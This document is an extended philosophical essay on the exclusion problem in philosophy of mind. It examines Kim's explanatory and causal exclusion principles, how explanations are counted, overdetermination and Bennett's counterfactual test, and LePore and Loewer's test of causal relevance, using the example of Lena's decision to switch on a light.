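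Davidson denied that excluding a second cause also excludes a second explanation. He argued that causation relates particular events, while a sufficient explanation relies on laws and therefore concerns kinds of event, and that only someone who confuses the two would infer the second exclusion from the first. Tyler Burge, another critic of Kim, accepted that the physical world has no gaps that a mental cause needs to fill. He denied that this excludes causal explanations in other terms, any more than a complete account of one pattern in a carpet excludes a second pattern.

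Liu (2001), in *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*, suggests that Kim can answer both of them with a more modest claim than explanatory realism, namely that "*e* occurred because *c* caused it" is correct just in case *c* did cause *e*. It is hard to see how Davidson could object, since he insisted in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused it. Explanations need not all work this way. A plant may die because nobody watered it, and it is at least odd to say that an absence bore some relation to the plant. Elanor Taylor (2018) considers explanatory pluralism and explanatory antirealism as alternatives to the realist view. But the friend and the physiologist both claim to say what produced the movement of Lena's finger, so it is fair to hold them to a realist standard.

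The modest claim does not lead to exclusion, because it requires only that each explanation cite a real cause, and two explanations can cite the same one. To get from one cause to one explanation, Kim needs a further claim about when two explanations are really the same.

Kim also appealed to Ockham's razor, the maxim that we should not multiply things beyond necessity. If the physiological event was enough for the climbing, he argued, the man would have climbed whether or not he had the belief and the desire, which are therefore irrelevant. This repeats Malcolm's second step, and Goldman's reply applies to it. Kim acknowledged that the razor alone does not settle how many explanations are too many. "The exclusion principle does the difficult work", he wrote, because it sets the limit at one complete explanation. But if the razor cannot be used until the principle has set that limit, it gives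 us no reason to accept the principle.

### One cause, but how many explanations?

Sophie Gibb argued in 2009 that Kim's principle depends on an account of how to count explanations, and that no plausible account would support it. Moore reports her objection with the example of a rose. "The rose is red", "the rose is red or green" and "the rose is the colour of the apple" can all describe the same state of the flower. Similarly, two statements with different meanings can describe a single cause, and each can explain the effect because that cause produced it. There would then be two complete explanations but only one causal relation, which would violate neither explanatory realism nor causal exclusion.

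Kim's answer was to count explanations by the events they refer to. On his view, to explain *e* by *c* is to state that *c* caused *e*, so two statements that cite the same *c* as the cause of the same *e* give the same explanation. If Lena's decision is the firing of her neurons, the friend and the physiologist have given one explanation in two vocabularies, and there is no second explanation to exclude.

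Ausonio Marras objected in 1998 that "The earthquake caused the collapse of the building" is informative, while "The event that caused the collapse caused the collapse" is not. Yet if the earthquake was the event that caused the collapse, both sentences relate the same cause to the same effect, and on Kim's count anyone who has one explanation has the other. That is very hard to believe, since a person could be certain of the second sentence while still wondering whether it had been an earthquake or a bomb. Kim could not dismiss this as a point about psychology, because he agreed that explanations should improve our understanding.

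Moore, like Marras, counts explanations by meaning. His example is Socrates, who drank the poison because he wanted to honour the laws and believed that drinking it would do so. Socrates had this explanation of his behaviour but knew nothing about his neurons, so the neural explanation must be a different one. On this view, the friend and the physiologist have given two explanations, and Kim's principle threatens to exclude one.

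One way to escape this threat is to say that the two explanations explain different things. Marras held that any one thing can have only one complete and independent explanation, but he took the thing explained to be an event's being of a certain kind. On this view, the friend explains why Lena switched on the light, which is an action, and the physiologist explains why her finger moved. Malcolm knew an earlier version of this proposal and doubted that the two explanations could be kept separate. He thought that if neural causes fully account for the man's movements up the ladder, the man's intention cannot have brought him to the roof.

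Fred Dretske proposed a similar division, and Kim replied that it doubles the problem, because if physicalism is true, the second thing to be explained is also physical and has its own complete physical explanation, which the mental one must compete with. Dretske conceded the point. In *On Kim's exclusion principle*, Campbell and Moore (2009) examine several versions of the proposal and find that none of the standard ones entirely succeeds.

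If we count explanations by their meaning, we count too many. Suppose a baby cries because its bath is too hot, and a scientist says the baby cried because the mean kinetic energy of the water molecules had passed a certain level. The two explanations differ in meaning, and a parent may understand only one of them. But they don't compete, because the temperature of the water is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules.

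Counting explanations by the events they relate, as Kim does, treats too many descriptions as the same explanation. When Alice sneezed, the loud noise was the emission of the virus, so "the loud noise gave Bob his cold" and "the emission of the virus gave Bob his cold" relate the same two events. But only the second explains why Bob fell ill. Moore's *Explanatory exclusion and extensional individuation* mentions several critics who raise this objection.

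Both cases suggest counting explanations by the properties they cite. The parent and the scientist give one explanation because they cite one property of the water. The two remarks about Alice's sneeze are different explanations because being loud and carrying a virus are different properties. Counting this way also avoids a mistake that Gibb found in Marras, who treated every difference in how we describe an event as a difference in the event's properties. "Red" and "the colour of the apple" differ in meaning, but both can describe the same colour of a rose.

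If we count explanations this way, whether the friend and the physiologist have given one explanation depends on whether *M* and *N* are one property. If they are, Lena's case is like the baby's bath, and the explanations do not compete. If they are two, there are two explanations of the movement of Lena's finger. Although *M* and *N* belong to a single event, the friend still has to show that the event moved Lena's finger because it was a decision. Similarly, the loudness of the sneeze does not become relevant to its effect just because the loud noise was the emission of the virus.

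Kim's own account of events leads to the same conclusion. It holds that distinct properties make distinct events, so if *M* and *N* are two properties, the explanations that cite them are distinct even when we count explanations by events. For Kim, the explanations stop competing only if *M* and *N* are the same property, which non-reductive physicalists deny.

Gibb still argued that a far weaker principle, which requires no view about how to count explanations, creates a similar difficulty for dualism. If a decision never causes a movement, an explanation that cites it as the cause is false, however many explanations we allow. The real threat to the friend therefore comes from any reason to think that being a decision makes no difference to what an event causes.

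### Excluding dependent explanations as well

Kim's principle excludes only independent explanations, so it allows a mental explanation that depends on a physical one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* asks why dependent explanations should be allowed, given that Kim came to deny that dependent causes are. Moore holds that there can be only one complete explanation of any causal relation between events, and that this excludes even an explanation that depends on the complete one. For example, tiredness is the traditional explanation of sleep, and changes in neural connections may be the physical explanation. If the physical explanation is complete, Moore's principle implies that we could leave tiredness out.

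Moore grants that people may need different explanations. A grandfather who grew up with vinyl, for example, may not understand that his granddaughter is listening to a downloaded file, and may need to hear that she bought the new record. But Moore claims that once one explanation is complete, no fact about the causal relation is left undescribed. He says that we could then drop the others, not that we must. He imagines scientists who settle on another planet and speak only of H₂O, until a generation grows up that has never heard the word "water" but can still explain why the grass grows. He also borrows Richard Rorty's Antipodeans, who resemble us except that they learned neurology so early that they never developed a vocabulary for the mind.

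He then turns the principle against reductive physicalism, the view that mental causes are identical with physical ones.

1. If the mental cause is the physical cause, there is only one causal relation between that cause and the effect.
2. That causal relation has a complete physical explanation.
3. Once a causal relation has a complete explanation, nothing about it remains for a further explanation to describe.
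4. So if reductive physicalism is true, we could do without mental explanations.

On some versions of non-reductive physicalism, by contrast, Lena's decision and the neural event each have their own causal relation to the movement of her finger. A physical explanation describes only the neural event's relation, so a mental explanation is needed to describe the decision's. If Moore is right, Kim's position makes mental explanations dispensable, while non-reductive physicalism, which Kim attacked, could make them necessary.

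James Cornman defended the reductionist on this point in 1968. He said that even if a pain is a stimulation of certain nerve fibres, no sentence of neurophysiology means that the pain is intense, sharp and throbbing, so we could describe less without words for sensations. Moore asks in reply whether the physical explanation is complete. If it is, it leaves out no fact about the cause, even though it lacks those words.

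But a reductive physicalist can accept Moore's conclusion without much trouble. The colonists who speak only of H₂O are talking about water, and it is still true that water makes their grass grow. If Lena's deciding is the same thing as her neurons' firing, the Antipodeans refer to decisions whenever they refer to the right neural firings, and the friend's explanation is true even though they never use it. Moore quotes Andrew Melnyk, who asks why we should not drop such dispensable explanations as we dropped those that cited phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But chemists gave up phlogiston because there is no such substance, not because they found that the word was a second name for something they already recognized. Being replaceable is a much milder defect than the one that worried us about the loudness of Alice's sneeze, which had nothing to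 do with Bob's cold.

Moore acknowledges that the advantage for non-reductive physicalism is also conditional. On his account, mental explanations are necessary only if mental causes have their own causal relations to effects that already have sufficient physical causes. The causal exclusion principle forbids such relations, and Moore leaves the defence of them to others.

### Purposes

*Mechanism and purpose* (2012) offers a counterexample to Kim's principle. It argues that a scientific explanation needs an invariance relation, roughly a connection that holds steady while other things vary, and a description that shows how the connection works. The connection is between a mechanism and its effect in a mechanistic explanation, and between a goal and the means to it in a purposive one. On this view each sort of explanation is complete, and we lose something if we replace either with the other.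 Anything that contributes to a goal can therefore have two complete explanations.

Lena's action fits this description. If the light had worked by a cord, she would have pulled it, and if the switch had been across the room, she would have walked to it. Her movements would have changed to suit the same goal. A description of the firing pattern that produced this particular press leaves this out, so the friend knows something that the physiologist has not mentioned.

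Whether this refutes Kim depends on what connects the goal with the means. If the connection is not causal, the example counts against Kim's principle as he worded it, since one event would have two complete and independent explanations. But Liu argues that Kim could allow non-causal explanations and claim only that an event has a single causal explanation. The example does not count against that narrower principle.

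It is doubtful, though, that a purposive explanation of a human action can avoid making a causal claim. The lit room cannot have moved Lena's finger, because the room was still dark when her finger moved. Her wanting the room to be lit came before the movement. Davidson's man has three reasons to move his hand, and the movement may serve all three goals equally well, so we cannot tell from the connection between goal and means which goal he moved it for. If he moved it to greet his friend, that want must have had some part in producing the movement that the others did not have.

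So when the friend says that Lena pressed the switch in order to light the room, she is claiming that Lena's desire to light it helped cause her finger to move. The physiologist has already given a sufficient cause of the same movement. If both are right, and being a decision is not the same property as being a firing of that pattern, the movement seems to have been caused twice over.

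## If one event has both properties, is its effect overdetermined?

An effect is overdetermined if it has two or more causes, each sufficient for it. In the usual example, two bullets from a firing squad enter a prisoner's heart at the same instant, and either alone would have killed him. Hardly anyone thinks that the movement of Lena's finger was overdetermined in this way, let alone that all human actions are. Kim's causal exclusion argument against non-reductive physicalism relies on this reluctance to accept overdetermination.

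### The argument about events

Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, presents the argument as five claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. With slight changes of wording, they are:

- **Distinctness:** mental events, or mental properties, are distinct from physical ones.
- **Completeness:** every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- **Efficacy:** some mental events have physical effects, and some have them because of their mental properties.
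- **Exclusion:** an effect with one sufficient cause has no second one at the same time, except where it is overdetermined.
- **Non-overdetermination:** the effects of mental causes are not systematically overdetermined in the way that deaths by firing squad are.

Suppose that Lena's decision and the firing of her neurons are two events, as on Kim's account of events, and that the decision was sufficient to move her finger. The movement was physical, so by completeness it also had a sufficient physical cause, presumably the firing. Exclusion then implies that the movement was overdetermined. The same reasoning implies that every other action is overdetermined too, which contradicts non-overdetermination. Epiphenomenalists avoid this contradiction by rejecting efficacy. Kim thought that physicalists should reject distinctness.

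Completeness allows a physical event to have non-physical causes, as long as it also has a sufficient physical cause. Physicalists can hardly deny it, and some of their opponents accept it too. David Chalmers endorses it even though he is a property dualist, someone who thinks that some mental properties are something over and above the physical world. Descartes rejected it because he thought that souls intervene in what brains do. The usual evidence for completeness is scientific. Physiologists can trace a finger's movement back through the forearm muscles and the nerves to the brain, and Hallman, who defends Bennett, observes that the physical story seems to have no gaps. If physical laws leave some things to chance, completeness can be restated as the claim that earlier physical conditions fix the probability of every physical event. Bennett thinks that this change makes little difference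 to the argument.

The word "sufficient" matters in the exclusion claim. Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, imagines a jury of two that can convict only if both members agree. Both vote to convict, and the defendant goes to prison. The votes are simultaneous causes of his imprisonment, but neither is sufficient without the other, and nobody would call it overdetermined. Lena's case is harder because the firing was sufficient to move her finger.

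Bennett compares the mental cause to a qualified job applicant who finds that there are no vacancies. According to the exclusion argument, a decision cannot cause a finger to move because the movement already has a sufficient physical cause. The argument does not depend on decisions being the wrong sort of thing to move fingers. A non-reductive physicalist can therefore answer it by explaining why one sufficient cause does not exclude another, without explaining how decisions move fingers.

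### The argument about properties

If Lena's decision is the firing of her neurons, as Davidson held, the argument about events does not arise, because efficacy and completeness then concern the same cause and there is no second cause to compete with it. But Stephen Yablo objected in 1992 that this reply "only relocates the problem from the particulars to their universal features". He meant that the event's physical properties may still leave its mental properties with no causal role. In Lena's case, the relocated argument is as follows.

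1. One event in Lena's brain caused her finger to move, and that event had both *M* and *N*.
2. *M* and *N* are distinct properties.
3. The event's having *N* was sufficient, in the circumstances, for it to cause the movement.
4. If an event's having one property is sufficient for it to cause an effect, the event does not also cause that effect in virtue of a distinct property, unless the two properties overdetermine the effect.
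5. *M* and *N* do not overdetermine the movement.
6. So the event did not cause the movement in virtue of *M*.

Token identity makes the mental event and the physical event one event, but it doesn't rule out the claim that the event's mental and physical properties are distinct. That is the only claim of distinctness the overdetermination argument needs when it is applied to properties instead of events. The decision still causes the movement, but perhaps not in virtue of being a decision.

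Schlosser, in *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination*, replies that the argument about properties does not follow from the argument about events. Completeness concerns causes, and if causes are events, it implies that some physical event was sufficient for the movement, but not that the event was sufficient because of its physical properties. Schlosser adds that exclusion and overdetermination also concern causes. Since *M* and *N* are properties of one cause, they cannot be rival causes.

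He is right that the argument about properties needs premises of its own. But anyone who accepts completeness for the usual reasons will probably accept that having *N* was sufficient. The physiologist explains Lena's movement by voltages, calcium and the pull of muscle fibres, and nothing in that explanation depends on the content of her decision. If a physical event could count as a sufficient physical cause even though its physical properties were causally irrelevant, completeness would be compatible with Lena's finger moving only because of *M*, and nobody who believes in completeness has that in mind.

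Two properties of a single event can also overdetermine an effect. Suppose that a firework explodes near a horse, and the horse bolts. Either the flash or the bang alone would have frightened it, so the brightness and loudness of the one explosion overdetermined the horse's flight. Kroedel makes a similar point about a bee that a single flower attracts by both its smell and its colour. An effect with only one cause can therefore still be overdetermined. The horse's flight was overdetermined because the explosion could have been bright and silent, or loud and dark, and would have frightened the horse either way.

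### Firing squads and fists

Suppose someone punches a hole in a sheet of plasterboard. The fist made the hole, and so did the knuckles. The fist is not identical with the knuckles, since it also includes the fingers and thumb. Yet nobody would say that the board broke twice over, or think it a coincidence that the fist and the knuckles arrived together, because the knuckles are part of the fist. The two riflemen, by contrast, could have fired separately.

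In *Overdetermination and Elimination*, Árnadóttir calls cases like the firing squad standard overdetermination. The causes are independent, so if we removed one without replacing it, the other would still produce the effect. She calls it weak overdetermination when an effect has two distinct, simultaneous sufficient causes and one depends on the other. Her examples include a statue and the lump of clay that constitutes it. If someone throws the statue through a window, both break the window. Many philosophers count the statue and the clay as two things because only the clay could survive being squashed.

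Almost everyone agrees that Lena's movement was not overdetermined in the standard sense. Kim's exclusion principle makes an exception for "genuine" overdetermination, by which he meant separate and independent causal chains meeting in one effect. Árnadóttir points out that the principle therefore forbids weak overdetermination. Kim thought the principle was "practically an analytic truth with not much content". That is a fair description of the claim that no effect has two *independent* sufficient causes unless it is overdetermined. But Kim needed a principle that also rules out dependent causes, and the claim that a fist and its knuckles cannot both break a board is far from trivial.

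Still, non-reductive physicalists cannot simply assert that *M* and *N* are related like a fist and its knuckles. They have to explain why a close relation between two causes stops them from overdetermining their effect. Bennett thinks it unsatisfactory to insist that the mental and physical causes are distinct and then say, without argument, that they do not compete.

### Bennett's test

In *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003), Bennett bases her explanation on a test for overdetermination. Causes *A* and *B* overdetermine an effect only if the effect would still have occurred if *A* had happened without *B*, and would still have occurred if *B* had happened without *A*. Both conditionals must be non-vacuously true. On the standard account, "if *P* had been so, *Q* would have been so" is true if *Q* holds in those possible situations where *P* holds that are most like the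 actual one. If *P* is impossible, there are no such situations, and the conditional is vacuously true. The test gives the expected results in familiar cases.

| Case | Effect from *A* without *B*? | Effect from *B* without *A*? |
|---|---|---|
| Two riflemen, both with live rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Two riflemen, *B* with a blank | Yes | No |
| Two jurors who must agree | No | No |
| One event under two names | Impossible case | Impossible case |

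The test gives only a necessary condition for overdetermination. If Billy's stone shatters a bottle just before Suzy's stone would have, both conditionals are true, but only Billy's throw caused the shattering.

On Davidson's account, Lena's decision and the neural event belong in the last row, so they do not overdetermine anything. The test is more useful when we apply it to the two properties:

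- **(O1)** If Lena's brain event had been a decision to switch on the light without having pattern *N*, her finger would still have moved: (*M* & ¬*N*) □→ *E*.
- **(O2)** If the event had had pattern *N* without being a decision to switch on the light, her finger would still have moved: (*N* & ¬*M*) □→ *E*.

The box and arrow abbreviate "if … had been so, … would have been so", and *E* stands for the finger's moving.

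Multiple realisation means that (O1) is not vacuous, since Lena could have made the decision by way of another pattern. Kroedel argues, however, that conditionals of this kind are false. In his example, someone has a headache by way of firing C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as a stand-in for the physical basis of pain. To have the headache without those fibres, the person might need a different sort of fibre in his brain. Implanting it might disturb the outgoing connections, so his hand might not reach for the aspirin.

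That is plausible if the alternative realiser is very different from the actual one. But if *N* is a precise pattern, a slightly different pattern could be the alternative. Lena's neurons might have fired at 102 hertz instead of 100, and her finger would presumably have moved anyway. Kroedel replies that the movement then did not depend on the precise firing at all, which he takes as a reason not to identify events so finely. Even so, he admits that his argument against (O1) depends on facts about brains. Denying (O1) is also awkward for anyone who believes in mental causation, because it suggests that a decision can move a finger only together with one particular firing pattern.

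Bennett therefore concentrates on (O2), which can be read in two ways. On one reading, *N* is a larger property, *N*⁺, that includes everything physical needed to make the event a decision, such as how the neurons were connected to the rest of Lena's nervous system and which physical laws held.

1. If non-reductive physicalism is true, it is impossible for an event to have *N*⁺ without having *M*.
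2. So there is no possible situation in which the event has *N*⁺ and lacks *M*.
3. So "if the event had had *N*⁺ without *M*, Lena's finger would still have moved" is only vacuously true.
4. Overdetermination requires it to be non-vacuously true.
5. So *M* and *N*⁺ do not overdetermine the movement.

On the other reading, *N* is just the local firing pattern, which can occur without the decision. The same neurons might fire in the same way in a laboratory dish. But then no finger would move, so (O2) is false. Bennett's idea is that the surroundings that make the firing a decision also allow it to move the finger. On either reading, one of the conditions for overdetermination fails.

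Aimar (2011) criticizes Bennett's solution in *Counterfactuals, Overdetermination and Mental Causation*, and Kroedel reports that she disputes this suggestion about the surroundings. The suggestion does seem too simple. Suppose a surgeon cut most of the connections between the relevant neurons and the rest of Lena's brain but left the path to her forearm intact. The firing might then move her finger without being a decision. Bennett says only that conditionals like (O2) are typically false, and it is hard to say whether the surgeon's interference is a smaller departure from what actually happened than moving the neurons to a dish. Reading *N* as including the surroundings avoids the difficulty, since the surgeon has changed them.

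Another objection is that an effect can fail the test and still be overdetermined. In an example of Chiwook Won's that Hallman discusses, two sergeants shout "Advance" at the same moment, and their soldiers advance. A major had been about to order a retreat but kept quiet when he heard them both. If only one sergeant had given the order, the major would have ordered the retreat and the soldiers would have obeyed him. So neither conditional is true, though the advance looks overdetermined. Hallman replies that we should remove one sergeant's order and keep everything else the same, including the major's silence, because the test is meant to show whether the causes are independent. This is reasonable, but the conditionals then no longer describe what would have happened. It also commits Bennett to one of her two readings. If everything else must stay the same, we can't move Lena's neurons to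 a dish, and the whole defence depends on the claim that removing *M* while keeping *N* and its surroundings is impossible if physicalism is true.

Moore objected in 2017 that the more necessary the mental cause is for an effect, the less sufficient the physical cause becomes. If Lena's neurons would not have moved her finger without the decision, then their firing was apparently not sufficient to move it, which threatens completeness. If they would have moved it anyway, the decision seems unnecessary. Bennett acknowledges the tension and answers the worry about completeness. The neurons in the dish lack a connection to an arm, and that is a physical condition. Similarly, striking a match is sufficient to light it in a kitchen, even though it would not light without oxygen.

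This answer preserves the physical cause but gives no reason to think that *M* contributes to the effect. If the finger stays still entirely because the connections are missing, the falsity of (O2) is no evidence that being a decision contributes to the movement when the connections are there. Vacuity is no evidence either. Lena's brain event also had the property of being either a firing in pattern *N* or a clap of thunder. Nothing can have *N* and lack that property, so the two pass the test as easily as *N*⁺ and *M* do. Yet the event's being a firing or a clap of thunder is not why her finger moved. The test can therefore show that two properties do not overdetermine an effect even when one of them is irrelevant to it.

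This would not trouble Bennett, since she set out only to answer the exclusion argument. She does not claim that mental causes have any efficacy independent of physical ones, and she thinks that physicalists who want more than this have misunderstood their own view.

### Why a property dualist cannot use the escape

Property dualists also think that mental and physical properties are distinct, but they hold that a contingent law of nature connects the two. If that law had been different, Lena's brain could have been physically exactly as it was without her deciding anything. So dualists cannot say that (O2) is vacuous, even when *N* includes all the surroundings.

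Whether the dualist can deny (O2) depends on which possible situations are most like ours. On David Lewis's account, these are the ones that avoid large, widespread breaches of our laws and match our world exactly over as large a region as possible. To remove *M* and keep *N*, the dualist can suppose one small local breach of the law that links them. Everything physical stays the same, so if completeness is true, Lena's finger still moves. (O2) is therefore true for the dualist, and not vacuously. She also thinks that *M* could occur without *N*, and if she denies that the finger would have moved in that case, she casts doubt on whether *M* was sufficient. So she has no reason to reject the exclusion claim, and must accept epiphenomenalism, deny completeness, or accept overdetermination of the firing-squad kind.

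She could instead count a situation with different neurons but unbroken laws as more similar to ours than one with a tiny violation of them. Bennett replies that this would give the wrong result for other conditionals. When a barometer falls before a storm, we do not want to say that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm. But if we have to keep the laws intact, we must suppose that the air pressure was different, and then there would have been no storm.

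Kroedel gives dualists another way out by supposing that the laws linking minds and brains are harder to break than ordinary laws of nature. He concedes that (O2) is still true, because the nearest situation with *N* and without *M* breaks one such law and changes nothing else. His dualist therefore has to deny (O1), with all the uncertainty about alternative realisers. Bennett allows that if there is a coherent dualism on which physical properties necessitate mental ones absolutely, its supporters may use her solution, but she doubts that such a view would deserve to be called dualism.

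### What is wrong with overdetermination?

The arguments so far assume that systematic overdetermination would be bad. Sider (2003) asks why in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?* He was reviewing a book in which Trenton Merricks argues that baseballs do not exist, because if they did, they and their atoms would overdetermine the breaking of windows. Sider finds three definite complaints in this debate, and suspects that philosophers also rely on a "phantom" complaint that nobody has spelled out.

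One objection to overdetermination is that one cause already produces the effect, leaving nothing for the other to do. According to Sider, this relies on a picture of causation as a fluid that the potential causes of an effect have to share, so that once a baseball's atoms have used it up, none is left for the baseball. He thinks that nobody accepts this picture. The main theories of causation all allow an effect to have both a mental and a physical cause, whether they explain causation by laws, raised probabilities, or what would have happened without the cause.

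That goes a little too far, because Kim did come to defend something like this picture. By 2007 he was describing the causation in human action as a real connection between cause and effect, consisting in the flow of energy or the transfer of momentum. Barry Loewer thinks this explains why the exclusion principle seemed obvious to Kim, because if the neurons have already supplied the push, there is no place for a second one. Árnadóttir answers that the statue and the clay deliver the same push to the window, so no second push is needed. Bennett likewise suggests that two events might supply one dose of energy between them.

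Another difficulty, which Kroedel points out, is that muscles contract by what philosophers call double prevention. Calcium stops something from blocking the sites where two proteins, myosin and actin, bind to each other, which lets the muscle pull. No energy passes from the release of calcium to the contraction. If a sufficient cause must always transfer something to its effect, the firing of Lena's neurons was not a sufficient cause of her finger's movement, and the physiologist's explanation fails along with the friend's.

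A looser theory of causation would not necessarily dissolve the problem. Bennett notes that even those who explain causation by counterfactual dependence, meaning that the effect depends on whether the cause occurred, want to distinguish firing squads from ordinary cases. A theory on which both kinds of effect have two causes cannot distinguish them by its account of causation alone, so we also need to know how the causes are related.

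The second complaint is that overdetermination would be a coincidence. Sider imagines a paranoid man who thinks that two independent gunmen are responsible for every shooting. One reason to think him deluded is that nothing would explain why the gunmen always shoot at the same moment. But it is no coincidence that the decision and the neural firing occur together if one necessitates the other. Sider adds that the necessity need not be absolute to answer the complaint, so a dualist who believes in laws linking minds and brains can give the same reply, even though she fails Bennett's test.

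Kroedel goes further and argues that we could accept overdetermination without treating actions like executions. An Alsatian may be a more typical mammal than a whale, but it doesn't follow that whales are not mammals, or that they are rare. The firing squad is likewise only one kind of overdetermination. If one rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still have died. But if Lena had not decided to switch on the light, her finger would not have moved, and Kroedel thinks it would not have moved without the neural firing either. This is compatible with (O1) and (O2), because the most similar situation in which Lena does not decide is normally one in which the neural firing is missing too.

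The last definite complaint that Sider considers appeals to parsimony. One gunman usually explains a shooting, and it would be gratuitous to suppose a second. Similarly, if neurons explain every movement, there seems to be no reason to believe in decisions as well. Sider thinks this is the only sensible objection, but that it shows only that we cannot argue for irreducible mental properties merely on the ground that something has to cause our movements. We may have other reasons to believe in them. Nor does parsimony support Kim's conclusion that irreducible mental properties would have no effects, since a second gunman might have fired even if we had no reason to believe in him.

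Árnadóttir doubts that replacing decisions with physical conditions gives us a simpler theory. To say which physical conditions play the causal role of decisions, we may have to identify them as the ones that realise decisions. She compares Merricks's view to that of a dieter who refuses a slice of cake but asks for some cake particles arranged in the shape of a slice.

Bernstein (2016) argues in *Overdetermination Underdetermined* that distinguishing kinds of overdetermination leaves non-reductive theories with nearly everything they had to explain. As Kroedel reports her view, the extra causation in ordinary cases is easy to explain, since it comes from a second gunman and goes into the force with which the heart is hit. The challenge is to give a comparable account of the extra causation that a decision supplies. Kroedel answers with two neurons that are both connected to a third. If both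 fire, the third fires exactly as it would have done if only one of them had, so an overdetermining cause need not alter its effect. This example addresses where the extra causation goes, but it is less helpful about where it comes from, because the two neurons are separate things, whereas *M* and *N* belong to one event. On that point, Kroedel answers that the movement depends on the decision because of the movement's relation to the decision's possible realisers.

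### Kim's change of mind about dependent causes

Kim once accepted dependent causes. In 1984 he thought that a mental event could cause something by supervening on a physical event that caused it, in the way that large-scale causal relations generally depend on small-scale ones. His explanatory exclusion principle also allowed for explanations that depend on each other. By 1998 he thought that dependence was the source of the problem. If the decision and the firing are both supposed to be the full cause of the movement, he argued, the problem remains even if the decision depends on the firing, because the firing is the very event that threatens the decision's status as a cause.

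Kim's reason was that on any given occasion there is nothing more to having the mental property than having its realiser. He wrote that supposing the mental property brings further causal powers is "tantamount to belief in magic", and concluded that a distinct mental property would be redundant. Árnadóttir accepts the premise but not the conclusion. She thinks that Kim and Merricks both relied on the unstated assumption that if an effect has a sufficient cause, any distinct cause that is sufficient at the same time must have causal powers that the first lacks in those circumstances.

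This principle may owe its appeal to a more modest one, that whatever exists must have some causal powers. But something can have causal powers without having any that are unique to it. Árnadóttir compares the demand for unique powers with an argument of Lewis's, who asked why a plastic dishpan and the piece of plastic, if they are two things, don't weigh twice as much as one. Anyone who believes they are two things will expect them to share one weight, because they are made of the same matter. Similarly, if having *N* is all it takes to have *M* on this occasion, we should not expect *M* to add to *N*'s powers, and its failure to do so is no argument against it. Some non-reductive physicalists hold that the mental property's powers are among those of its realiser. *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* (Bennett 2024) compares this strategy with a related one.

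Part of the disagreement may come from how Kim understood non-reductive physicalism. Bennett points to a 2005 passage in which he set aside the idea that physical properties absolutely necessitate mental ones, because he considered it essentially reductionist. If so, the position he attacked is what Bennett calls property dualism, and she agrees that the exclusion argument threatens it.

Árnadóttir's reply removes a reason for thinking that *M* is redundant, but *M* would also add nothing to *N*'s powers if it had no effects. Sider admits that it is hard to say how an action with both a mental and a physical cause differs from the glass that a singer shatters by her pitch and not by her words. He insists that there could be a difference even if philosophers failed to analyse it. That is true, but the friend who explains Lena's movement by her decision would like to know whether the movement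 has a mental cause as well as a physical one, or is like the glass.

### Determination and causation

A more radical response is that completeness does not follow from physics. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, argue that physical theories describe how the state of a system changes over time but do not specify which parts of it cause which. Causes produce effects and not the other way round, yet many physical laws let us calculate an earlier state from a later one as well as the reverse. Nobody infers from this that the movement of Lena's finger caused her decision. To conclude that the movement had a sufficient physical cause because the physical state of Lena's brain and surroundings determined it, we have to assume that determination by physical states is all there is to causation.

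Ohmura and Kuniyoshi propose that scientists use two descriptions of the same system. The physical description gives the system's states and the laws by which they change, and in it physical states alone determine later physical states. The causal description uses variables and arrows to show what affects what, and an arrow can run from a mental variable to a physical one. Erasing the direction of the arrows must yield a physical description that breaks no physical law. In their own model, a large-scale state of the whole system influences its parts through feedback, and the whole and its parts consist of the same physical things.

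If they are right, determinism by itself does not exclude mental causes. If it did, it would exclude every cause not identified as one in a physical description, including the firing of Lena's neurons. But the physiologist's case for completeness rests on evidence about causes as well as on equations. For example, a finger moves when a surgeon stimulates its nerve. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that, in the causal description, physical states alone do not determine what happens next. So they keep physical determinism but reject completeness as a claim about causes, which is the claim the exclusion argument uses. Whether a causal description of Lena's brain needs an arrow from *M* as well as one from *N* then depends on what her finger would have done if the event had not been a decision to switch on the light.

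## Which test shows that a property of the cause mattered?

In 1987 Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer turned that question into a test of causal relevance. They wanted to defend Davidson against the charge that anomalous monism leaves mental properties idle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four conditions under which, on their view, an event *c*'s being *F* brings about an event *e*'s being *G*:

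1. *c* caused *e*.
2. *c* was *F* and *e* was *G*.
3. If *c* had not been *F*, *e* would not have been *G*.
4. *c*'s being *F* and *e*'s being *G* are logically and metaphysically independent.

The fourth condition excludes connections that hold by meaning alone. Lena's brain event had the property of causing a switch-pressing, and if it had lacked that property, its effect would not have been a switch-pressing. But this does not explain what enabled the event to cause one.

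If Lena's decision is a brain event, her case meets the first two conditions. It also meets the fourth, because a cramp can stop someone who has decided to press a switch, and people press switches by accident. In her case, the third condition is that her finger would not have moved as it did if the cause had not been a decision to switch on the light. This seems true, because if Lena had decided to sit in the dark, her finger would have stayed where it was.

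The third condition also distinguishes Lena's case from the singer's, which Sider found hard to do. If Ella had sung other words at 80 decibels, the glass would still have shattered, so the meaning of her words fails the test.

LePore and Loewer argued that Davidson could accept all this. He denied only that strict laws link the mental to the physical, and a law need not be strict to support a conditional. Striking a match lights it only if other things are equal, but when a match has just lit, we can confidently say that it would not have lit if nobody had struck it.

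### Screening off

But the third condition is too easy to meet. If Alice's sneeze had not been loud, it would probably have been a feeble one that expelled very little virus, and Bob would have stayed well. The loudness therefore passes the test, although it had nothing to do with his cold. LePore and Loewer considered this kind of objection. The objection suggests a stricter test, in which we imagine the event without *F* but keep its other properties that might be responsible for the effect. A quiet sneeze with just as much virus would still have made Bob ill, so its loudness fails this test. Philosophers say that the virus screens off the loudness.

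If Lena's brain event had lacked *M* but kept its physical properties, her finger would apparently still have moved, because for Davidson those properties figure in an exceptionless law. The physical properties therefore seem to screen off the mental one.

LePore and Loewer conceded this but replied that *M* also screens off *N*. If the event had still been a decision to switch on the light but had lacked the firing pattern *N*, Lena would have pressed the switch anyway, through some other pattern. If being screened off showed that a property was irrelevant, the firing pattern would be irrelevant too, and hardly anyone accepts that. They concluded that the stricter test is too demanding.

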